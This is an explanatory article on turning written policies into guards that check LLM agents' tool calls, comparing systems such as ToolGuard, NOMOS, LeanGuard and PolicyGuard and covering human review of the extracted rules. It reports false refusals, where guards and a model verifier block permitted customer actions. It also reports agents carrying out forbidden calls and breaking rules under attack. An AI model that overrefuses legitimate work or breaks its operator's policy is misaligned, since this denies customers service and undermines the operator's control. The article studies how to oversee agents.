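A conventional program first generates more than 800 lines of code from the tool specifications, with data types, tool signatures and empty functions. The model then fills in one guard function per rule. A type checker and the tests check each function, and the model rewrites it until everything passes or the attempts run out. Programmers call this test-driven development because the tests exist before the code.

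### What passing tests can miss

A guard with a limit of 20 or 30 hours instead of 24 would pass both tests above. Two more tests, one just under 24 hours and one just over, would catch these mistakes.

More examples do not help if the model has misread the policy. Suppose it overlooks "otherwise" in the 2024 wording and concludes that economy customers always need insurance. It then writes that rule and lists an uninsured customer who cancels after 18 hours as a violation. The guard blocks the cancellation, as the test expects, so the test passes. If the model instead writes correct code, the test fails and the repair loop can make the code wrong. Using another model for the code does not solve this. In ToolGuard's fully automatic run, GPT-4o wrote the rules and examples and GPT-4.1 wrote the code, so the rules and tests still came from the same reading of the policy. The tests need to come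 from a separate source, such as a person who works from the policy without seeing the extracted rules.

Testing each rule on its own, as ToolGuard does, also misses faults in how rules combine, such as those caused by wrongly splitting a rule at "or". Finding these faults requires testing the whole guard with every relevant fact filled in.

For cancellations, the five facts about eligibility plus confirmation and flights already flown give 2⁷ = 128 cases. A program can run all of them almost instantly, but somebody has to supply the right answers. Nine cases written by hand would catch most of the likely mistakes:

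- four customers who each qualify on exactly one ground;
- one who qualifies on none;
- one with insurance that does not cover the reason;
- one with a covered reason but no insurance;
- two who qualify but have either not confirmed or already flown part of the trip.

#### Replaying old conversations

Yu and colleagues test the rules on recorded conversations, which the extracting model cannot influence. In each conversation, an agent without a guard completed its task. They replay the conversations and count how often each rule would have blocked one of the agent's calls. A rule that blocks at least 90% of the calls to a tool in these successful conversations is probably wrong.

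The replay exposed a serious error in a rule extracted from a telecom policy. The policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the extracted rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed all the static checks, but it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in the replay. The same condition also guarded the tool that resumes a suspended line, where it blocked none of 44 calls, so the developers needed to remove it only from the payment tool.

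The method needs a set of recorded conversations, and a completed task does not prove that every call in it followed the policy. The method also misses rules that are wrong only some of the time. It missed the airline rule that wrongly stops basic economy customers from changing cabin, because the rules on the flight-change tool together blocked only 72% of calls to that tool.

### ToolGuard's results in 2025

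To measure the finished guards, one of Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand and another reviewed them. The tests cover the six airline tools that change data, with 25 allowed cases and 36 forbidden ones. Each score is an average over the tools:

| Model that wrote the code | Source of the rules and examples | Tests passed | Range across tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Hand-made mapping | 82% | 54–100% |
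| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Hand-made mapping | 80% | 50–100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Hand-made mapping | 72% | 0–100% |
| GPT-4o | Hand-made mapping | 31% | 0–61% |
| GPT-4.1 | Mapping generated by GPT-4o | 75% | 54–100% |

With GPT-4.1, replacing the hand-made mapping of rules to tools with a generated one lowered the share of tests passed by seven percentage points. Even with the hand-made mapping, 18% of the tests failed, so writing the code caused more errors than extracting the rules. GPT-4o's guards did worse than a guard that blocked every call, which would pass all 36 forbidden cases, or 59% of the tests. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones write much better code.

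#### Pass^k

A guard that works only on some days is of little use to a company, so the benchmark reports reliability as pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of *k* attempts. If it succeeded in *c* of *n* recorded attempts, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the tasks. An agent that completes a task in seven of ten attempts has a pass^1 of 0.7 on that task. Its pass^2 is 21/45, or about 0.47, and its pass^10 is 0, because not all ten attempts succeeded.

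Zwerdling and colleagues ran an agent ten times on each of 22 airline tasks in which the customer requests something the policy forbids:

| Method | Pass^1 | Pass^10 | Tasks completed all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 0.450 | 0.227 | 5 of 22 |
| Policy shown again before each action | Slightly higher | At most 0.273 | At most 6 of 22 |
| ToolGuard, fully automatic | 0.685 | 0.500 | 11 of 22 |

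Reminding the agent of the policy before every action helped it complete at most one more task, even though the reminders produced many warnings. Showing the full document again produced 786 warnings across 141 of the 220 runs, while ToolGuard raised 217 in 100 runs. But the agent could ignore the reminders, whereas ToolGuard stopped the call.

All 22 of these tasks involve a forbidden request, so a guard that blocked far too much could still have scored well, and the experiment provides little evidence about false refusals.

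### Results that say little about extraction

Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on about 3,000 recorded runs of web agents, some safe and some in which attacks had made the agent break a rule. ShieldAgent classified about 91% of the runs correctly, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe runs, and reported 90.1% of the broken rules. When GPT-4o checked the same rules one by one, it classified about 82% of the runs correctly and wrongly flagged 15–18% of the safe ones.

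This is good evidence that ShieldAgent applies its rules well, but the 90.1% doesn't measure how much of the policy it extracted. The attacks aimed to make the agent break rules that the system had already extracted. If extraction misses an obligation, no attack targets it, and the omission doesn't affect the score. ShieldAgent could have missed half of a handbook and still scored 90%.

ShieldAgent's main experiments compare it only with other guards, not with a version of itself that skips refinement. ToolGuard's tests have the same gap, since they compare hand-made rules with the pipeline's final output but not with its first draft.

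Datla and colleagues also compared an assistant that had safeguards derived from HIPAA with an otherwise identical assistant that had none. A language model judged how often each broke the rules, including on prompts that disguised a forbidden request or built it up from several parts. This design can measure the safeguards' overall effect, but not how much of it comes from repeated criticism and revision. They tested that step directly only by comparing extracted rules with and without repair, and the results were mixed.

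### NOMOS and LeanGuard

Two systems from late 2026 provide much more evidence on how guards affect agents. In NOMOS, by Yu and colleagues, a model extracts the rules but has to choose their conditions from a list that people prepared. For *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) had a model draft the rules and then corrected them by hand. These rules are programs in Lean, a language also used to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

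| | NOMOS | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10 for the airline, 5 for retail | 45 for airline, retail and telecom |
| Agents | Gemma-4-26B; Llama-3.3-70B on some tasks | Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters |
| Forbidden calls carried out without a guard | Airline 234 of 353; retail 188 of 611 | At least 33 |
| With the guard | Airline 3 of 116; retail 40 of 582 | 0 |
| Tasks completed without and with the guard | Airline 39.2% and 47.6%; retail 52.4% and 50.2% | 72.7% and 70.9% |
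| Evidence of false refusals | 4 among 43 airline refusals examined | 164 of 1,702 blocked calls broke only rules stricter than the policy |

(The NOMOS figures in the table are for Gemma.)

The two systems' violation counts are not comparable. LeanGuard's replay of unguarded conversations could not check for missing confirmation, the reason for most of NOMOS's blocks, so its count of 33 is a minimum. LeanGuard's count of zero also follows from its design, because it allows a call only if its rules permit it, and Sankar and colleagues then count violations of those same rules. Yu and colleagues avoided this circularity by scoring NOMOS with a separate set of hand-written rules. These rules could detect violations of clauses that the model never extracted, and two such clauses account for 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations.

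#### Does the agent still do its job?

NOMOS raised Gemma's success on the airline tasks by 8.4 points, and Llama's from 22.8% to 46.8%. According to *PolicyGuard*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks call for a refusal, so an agent that never changed a booking could pass up to 48% of the tasks. Much of Llama's improvement probably comes from making fewer changes, since it made only 28 state-changing calls in 250 conversations with NOMOS, down from 413 without it.

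Retail is a better test, because 107 of its 114 tasks require a change. The number of state-changing calls and the success rate hardly fell there, while violations dropped from 30.8% of calls to 6.9%. Yu and colleagues also measured the share of retail conversations that succeeded without a violation. It rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, but nearly all of the gain disappears if one "yes" is allowed to confirm several announced changes.

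They also compared three sets of airline rules in the same guard. The agent completed 47.6% of the tasks with the rules Gemma extracted, 46.4% with rules from a stronger model, and 42.8% with 16 hand-written rules. Fifty tasks are too few to show that the sets are equally good, but there is no sign in these results that hand-written rules lead to better service.

LeanGuard's results depend partly on what the guard tells the agent when it blocks a call. When the guard reported only that the call had not gone through, success fell from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9%. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, success was 70.9%, and the difference from no guard was no longer statistically significant. Agents also repeated the same blocked call less often. Although the average drop was small, success in retail still fell by 7.9 points.

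In another experiment, Sankar and colleagues searched for small corrections that would make a blocked call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. For 88 of 252 calls with a wrong argument, the program found a correction and proved that the rules allow it, typically in two milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so the effect on the agents' success is unknown.

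#### False refusals

False refusals are harder to count than violations because somebody has to establish that the blocked call was allowed. Independent tests can miss them by repeating the model's misreading, even when people write the tests. On the airline tasks, NOMOS would have blocked 228 calls in the unguarded conversations, and the separate hand-written rules also prohibited all of them. But the people who wrote those rules had misread the basic economy sentence in the same way as the model. A second opinion from Claude Sonnet 4.5, together with a check of the records, revealed four false refusals among 43 blocks in successful conversations. In all four, the customer wanted to change only the cabin.

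In LeanGuard, two of the hand-corrected rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and 164 blocked calls broke only those rules. A fault in how the software handled prices caused another 72 calls to be blocked.

Much larger losses are possible. In a separate test of resistance to attacks, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Legitimate tasks were unaffected only in telecom, where they rarely require a change to records.

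### Letting a model read the conversation

*PolicyGuard* (June 2026) argues for using a language model as the guard, because whether a tool call is allowed can depend on the conversation before it. For example, a booking is allowed if the customer has confirmed it and a violation if she has not, but the tool call is identical in both cases. A guard that checks only the call will therefore get one of them wrong. The paper counts 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy as dependent on the conversation or on an earlier lookup.

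Besides the conversation and the policy, the verifier gets a checklist for the tool, and when it blocks a call it tells the agent what is missing. The experiments used the same model as agent and verifier, and ran every airline task four times. The table gives the number of tasks that succeeded in all four runs:

| Agent | Type of task | No guard | ToolGuard | Dialogue verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
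| GPT-5.4 | Refusal required (24) | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| | Change required (26) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Refusal required (24) | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| | Change required (26) | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Refusal required (24) | 18 | 19 | 24 |
| | Change required (26) | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The Claude rows show how false refusals can make a good agent less useful. Without a guard, Claude reliably handled 23 of the 24 forbidden requests. ToolGuard added the last one, but Claude no longer reliably completed eight of the 13 tasks in which it had made an allowed change. As agents get better at following the policy unaided, a guard prevents fewer violations and can wrongly block more correct actions.

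However, this comparison may be unfair to ToolGuard. *PolicyGuard* says that ToolGuard's guards cannot see the conversation, but Zwerdling and colleagues list the chat history among the guards' inputs. NOMOS also reads the customer's messages with ordinary code. The argument about identical calls therefore shows that a guard needs the conversation, but not that a language model has to read it. The case for using a model depends on how well it handles unexpected phrasing.

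Even there, a model can be as rigid as a keyword search. One customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini verifier blocked the call because the answer was not simply "yes". The agent completed this task in all four runs without the verifier, but only once with it. Models can also accept claims too readily. In another case, the verifier accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, but the booking system rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low.

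#### Cost and consistency

The verifier costs little to run. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, it raised the cost of 200 conversations from $10.83 to $13.08, or about one cent per conversation. The delay it adds is more noticeable, at 13 seconds per task with GPT-5.4 and 45 with Gemini. Using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier removed nearly all of the delay, but the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in all four attempts fell from 58% to 52%.

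Yu and colleagues reply that code does the same job with almost no computation. Their version of the dialogue verifier made 347 model calls in 250 airline conversations, while NOMOS made none and needed about three microseconds per decision. Task success was nearly the same, at 47.2% with the verifier and 47.6% with NOMOS. The verifier scored higher on pass^5, at 38.0% versus 32.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

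The dialogue verifier made agents more consistent, even though a model's verdicts can vary and those of code cannot. Gemini's pass^1 stayed at about 70% while its pass^4 rose from 48% to 60%, so it succeeded about as often overall but more reliably on the same tasks.

The stronger objection is that the verifier's performance depends on the model it uses. When Yu and colleagues replaced the verifier's model with one they ran on their own machines, pass^5 fell to 16.0%, half of NOMOS's score. A company that relies on a dialogue verifier should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the verifier's model, even if the policy hasn't changed.

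## What human reviewers should check

Programs and models check the rules for missing passages, faulty logic and false quotations before a reviewer receives them. Each check misses some errors, so the reviewer has to repeat part of the work. Running the loop again also cannot settle questions that the policy document doesn't answer.

### What the policy leaves open

The airline policy, for example, leaves open whether a customer with a basic economy ticket may upgrade first and then change the flight. If most runs of a model give the same answer, that shows which reading the model tends to produce, but the airline may have intended the other one. Someone responsible for the policy has to decide, and should then reword the document to remove the ambiguity before the next extraction.

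SAGE, the system Sedigin and colleagues built for data-labelling guidelines, writes a specific question for a manager when it finds that a guideline is ambiguous or incomplete. The manager's answer can become a new rule. SAGE produced 1,040 questions about 3,896 extracted rules, roughly one for every four. An organisation should therefore expect to spend time deciding what its policy means as well as correcting the model.

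A solver can show that two rules conflict, but not which one the organisation wants to prevail. Someone has to decide that, and then write the exception into the rule it limits. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* explains that ranking the rules instead has no effect in formal logic.

The airline has to decide whether to pay for a new data source or staff time to check archived rules. For the insurance condition, it first has to estimate how many customers would lie about their reason and how much the refunds would cost.

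### Every rule, flagged rules or changes

Organisations can divide the work in three ways:

| What people read | Main advantage | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule | No model decides which rules deserve attention | Rules that the model never extracted |
| Flagged rules | Much less reading | Wrong rules that nothing flagged |
| Changes since the last approved version | Practical when the policy changes often | Old errors, and old rules that no longer fit the new ones |

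For a short policy, people can check every rule. Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator needs 5–8 minutes to write one atomic rule by hand. At that pace, writing the 32 airline rules in the *EDGEGEN* answer key would take about three to four hours, and checking them should be quicker. A company with thousands of rules has more reason to check only some of them.

SAGE sends only flagged rules to people. A model acting as judge scores each rule from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as clarity and completeness, and the lowest score decides what happens. If it is 4 or 5, the system approves the rule automatically. A 2 or 3 sends the rule to a person, and a 1 rejects it. Rules that the model inferred instead of finding in the text always go to a person. The results were:

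| | After scoring | After removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 2,782 (71.4%) | 2,698 |
| Sent to people | 1,114 (28.6%) | 1,081 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0 |

The system removed 117 duplicates, 84 of which the judge had already approved. That is 72%, almost exactly the judge's approval rate for all rules, so its scores did not help identify duplicates. Because the judge reads one rule at a time, it would have the same difficulty with any fault that involves two rules, such as a contradiction.

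SAGE's later consistency stage flagged 113 contradictions. But the queue for human review shrank by exactly 33 rules, the number of duplicates it had contained, so no approved rule seems to have been added to it because of a contradiction. If a queued rule conflicts with an approved one, the reviewer needs to see both, since the approved rule may be the wrong one.

The judge did better on individual rules, agreeing with experts on 93% of the 300 rules they labelled without seeing its decisions. Sedigin and colleagues report a precision of 0.941 and a recall of 0.974. If these figures refer to approvals, the judge approved about 14 of the roughly 70 rules that the experts would have held back, or a fifth. Those 14 make up about 6% of its approvals in the sample. At that rate, the 2,698 approved rules would include about 160 that an expert would not have approved.

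Automatic approval is therefore a reasonable way to decide what people read first, but reviewers still need to read the approved rules. The scoring stage discarded nothing, so a person has to remove any rule that is wrong but not a duplicate.

### ToolGuard's review screen

Zwerdling and colleagues built a screen to help reviewers find missing rules. For each tool, the reviewer highlights the relevant sentences in the policy, sees which parts of the document no rule covers yet, and can add the missing rules.

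Reviewers should check the rules one tool at a time. Suppose the model attached the confirmation requirement to the baggage tool but not to the cancellation tool, because the policy's list of examples omits cancelling. The policy sentence stating the requirement would appear as covered in a view of the whole document, but the view for the cancellation tool would show it as uncovered, and the reviewer could fix the omission.

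People can intervene at two points. After the model has written the rules and examples, but before it writes any code, a policy expert who cannot program can correct a rule. After the model has written the code, a programmer can edit the guard itself. It is better to correct an error in meaning in the rule, because the model then writes both the code and the tests from the corrected text. If someone corrects only the code, the old tests may fail, and the record still contains the wrong rule.

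Zwerdling and colleagues call human review "optional" and left it out of their fully automatic experiment. The package documentation, *AI Agents Policy Adherence*, says the rule writer and the code generator are separate components "by design", because a model's output varies and "the results need to be reviewed by a human". The documentation gives better advice for a real deployment, because guards from the fully automatic experiment failed a quarter of the hand-written tests.

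### Keeping human edits when the policy changes

Running the extraction again after a policy changes can undo a reviewer's work. Suppose a reviewer adds the confirmation rule for cancellations, and the airline later changes its baggage fees and regenerates all the rules. The model reads the same incomplete list of examples, so it may omit the confirmation rule again.

Zwerdling and colleagues recognise this problem and call for a procedure that carries people's changes to the code into future generation cycles, but they don't describe one.

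AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests a model's answers against logical rules, partly solves the problem of keeping corrections when a new document is added. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* tells developers to submit the complete existing set of rules with any new document, so that the service merges the new content into the old set. If the developer leaves out the old set, the new content replaces it and every correction in it is lost.

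Merging has the opposite risk, because it can keep an edit after the reason for it no longer applies. If a reviewer has corrected the cancellation window to 24 hours and the airline later extends it to 48, the corrected rule should not be kept. Each edit should therefore include a short reason and the position of the passage it depends on. If that passage changes, the edit goes back to a reviewer. Otherwise, it stays.

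Tests written by people offer extra protection against lost rules. For example, a test that checks whether unconfirmed cancellations are blocked will fail if the confirmation rule disappears, even if nobody remembers who added the rule. These tests should stay outside the files that the model regenerates.

### Correcting the part that is wrong

The contract-review system *PolicyGuard*, which Fujitsu researchers presented in June 2026, shows how to keep corrections small. It is unrelated to the dialogue verifier of the same name. The system checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's negotiating policy. For each rule, a language model answers several yes-or-no questions about the contract, and a solver uses a fixed formula to combine the answers. A wrong result can come from a question, from the formula, or from a contract with unusual circumstances, and the paper describes one case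 of each.

One rule included a question about whether the contract required the parties to mark information as confidential "at the time of disclosure". The policy concerned whether the disclosing party had to mark the information, so the words about timing could make the model answer "no" when a marking requirement existed. The reviewers reworded the question and left the formula unchanged. Similarly, an airline whose confirmation predicate accepted only the word "yes" would change the definition of confirmation and keep the rule that cancellation requires it.

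In another rule, the model answered every question correctly, but the formula combined the answers too broadly and flagged a clause that the reviewers considered acceptable. They simplified the formula and tested it on several differently structured clauses, because a formula adjusted to fit one disputed clause might fail on the next. They kept the questions they had removed from the formula, since other rules used the same facts. A cancellation rule that has "and" between its alternatives also needs its formula corrected. Rewording its predicates would not help, because they are already correct.

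The third rule correctly flagged a clause that met its condition, but the legal reviewers read the rest of the contract and decided that the agreement needed no action. They recorded an exception for that contract and left the rule unchanged. Changing the rule might have caused it to miss real problems in later contracts. Similarly, an airline manager who lets one bereaved customer cancel outside the policy should record an exception. If a developer loosens the eligibility rule to match, every later customer gets the same concession.

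The paper summarises its approach as applying "the narrowest appropriate correction". Reviewers can do this only if they can inspect the questions and the formula separately, which is another reason to keep predicates small. With GPT-4.1, the system made the right decision in 93.4% of 475 combinations of policy and contract, compared with 75.8% when the same model received both documents and a direct question. The paper does not measure how much the reviewers' corrections contributed.

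### Approving proposed fixes

AWS documents a fuller review process. The main steps, described in *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* and AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy*, are:

1. **Inspect the rules.** The service warns about contradictions and unused variables. People also look for near-duplicate variables and for rules without an "if" part. A rule that simply states "the employee is eligible for parental leave", for example, makes everyone eligible.
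2. **Compare the rules with the document.** In the fidelity report, which links rules to source statements, a statement without any rules or variables may be one the model missed.
3. **Judge generated scenarios.** The service invents situations that the rules permit and shows the ones most likely to be wrong first. The reviewer marks each as possible or impossible and explains what is wrong with the impossible ones.
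4. **Write questions and answers.** These tests also cover the step in which a model translates ordinary language into variables.
5. **Approve the changes.** The service turns the reviewer's feedback into proposed changes, and a person accepts them on a separate screen.

If a test fails, AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends checking the translation before the rules. For example, the model may have translated "2 years" of service as 2 months, and the eligibility rule may be correct as written. Changing it would then introduce an error.

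In June 2026, AWS automated more of this work. Its service can now run repeatedly and work out which changes would make a policy pass its tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). But AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* states, "You approve every change before it takes effect."

A test with the wrong expected result can now lead the service to propose a wrong rule, so the reviewer should check a failed test against the policy before looking at the proposed fix.

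A fix can also remove a problem and create another. The troubleshooting guide gives an example with two conflicting rules:

$$\text{full-time} \to \text{eligible} \qquad\qquad (\text{months} \le 6) \to \lnot\text{eligible}$$

They contradict each other for a full-time employee who has worked for three months. The guide suggests merging them into one rule:

$$(\text{full-time} \land \text{months} > 6) \to \text{eligible}$$

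Merging the two rules removes the conflict but also the prohibition. The merged rule makes longer-serving full-time employees eligible and leaves open whether the three-month employee is eligible. If a chatbot told her that she could take leave, the service would no longer find a contradiction with the rules. Keeping the second original rule alongside the merged one solves this.

A reviewer who sees only that the warning has disappeared could easily approve the merged rule. The generated scenarios would help, because they could now include one in which a full-time employee with three months of service is eligible. AWS uses almost the same scenario as an example of what a reviewer should reject. After accepting any change, the reviewer should therefore generate new scenarios and rerun all the tests, not just the one that failed.

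### How reliable are the reviewers?

Datla and colleagues measured how often people agree when they extract rules by hand. Two annotators worked independently on each passage, after practising on 30 shared items, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, depended on the question:

| What the annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether a passage contains a rule | 0.83 |
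| Whether anyone could test the rule | 0.76 |
| What harm the rule addresses | 0.64 |
| Whom the rule binds | 0.63 |

People agreed well on where the rules are but noticeably less on whom they bind. For a guard, a similar question is which tools and customers a rule covers, so a second reviewer would be useful there. Datla and colleagues also found that their pipeline repeatedly had trouble with nested exceptions, negations and duties shared by several parties, so a second reviewer would be useful for those rules too.

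A reviewer and a model can agree on a rule and both be wrong. The people who wrote the reference rules for NOMOS misread the basic economy sentence in the same way as the model. Reviewers also usually start from a finished rule, whereas Datla and colleagues' annotators started from the policy text. Seeing the rule first can make the model's reading seem obvious. If most of the rules are right, reviewers may also begin to approve them without much thought, which is known as over-reliance.

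In SAGE, people spent about 7–9 minutes reviewing the rules from one complex document. An average document had nine or ten rules to review, and a complex one probably had more, so each rule probably got less than a minute. That may be enough time to spot an unclear sentence, but it is hardly enough to search a long guideline for an exception. SAGE also uses the rules that people approved without edits to calibrate its judge. If reviewers approve rules carelessly, the judge may learn to approve the same mistakes.

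An organisation can test its reviewer by planting a few faulty rules in the review list, such as one that lets every insured customer cancel, and counting how many the reviewer catches. It must remove the planted rules afterwards. Datla and colleagues used a similar method when they hid items with known answers among 5% of their annotators' assignments to see whether standards slipped.

The catch rate also helps in interpreting a random sample. If a reviewer who catches a share *d* of errors finds none in *n* randomly chosen rules, the true error rate is, with about 95% confidence, below

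$$\frac{3}{n \times d}$$

With a sample of 50 rules and a perfect reviewer, the limit is 6%. If the reviewer catches only half of the planted errors, the limit rises to 12%, and the company would need to sample 100 rules to bring it back to 6%.

### A review order

When time is limited, this order puts the errors that are hardest to notice later near the top:

1. **Uncovered text.** Read every passage without a rule, one tool at a time, and record why it needs none. This comes first because missed rules are the costliest errors.
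2. **Archived rules.** Decide for each one whether the organisation can accept leaving it unenforced, and who will handle the cases that matter.
3. **Alternatives and exceptions.** Look for "or", "unless", "otherwise" and "except", and try one customer who qualifies on each ground alone.
4. **Merged rules.** Compare each with the original wordings, and try to describe somebody who obeys one original and breaks the other.
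5. **A random sample of approved rules.** Draw it from the rules that no check flagged. If it contains a serious error, look for the same error in the remaining rules before anyone installs the guards.
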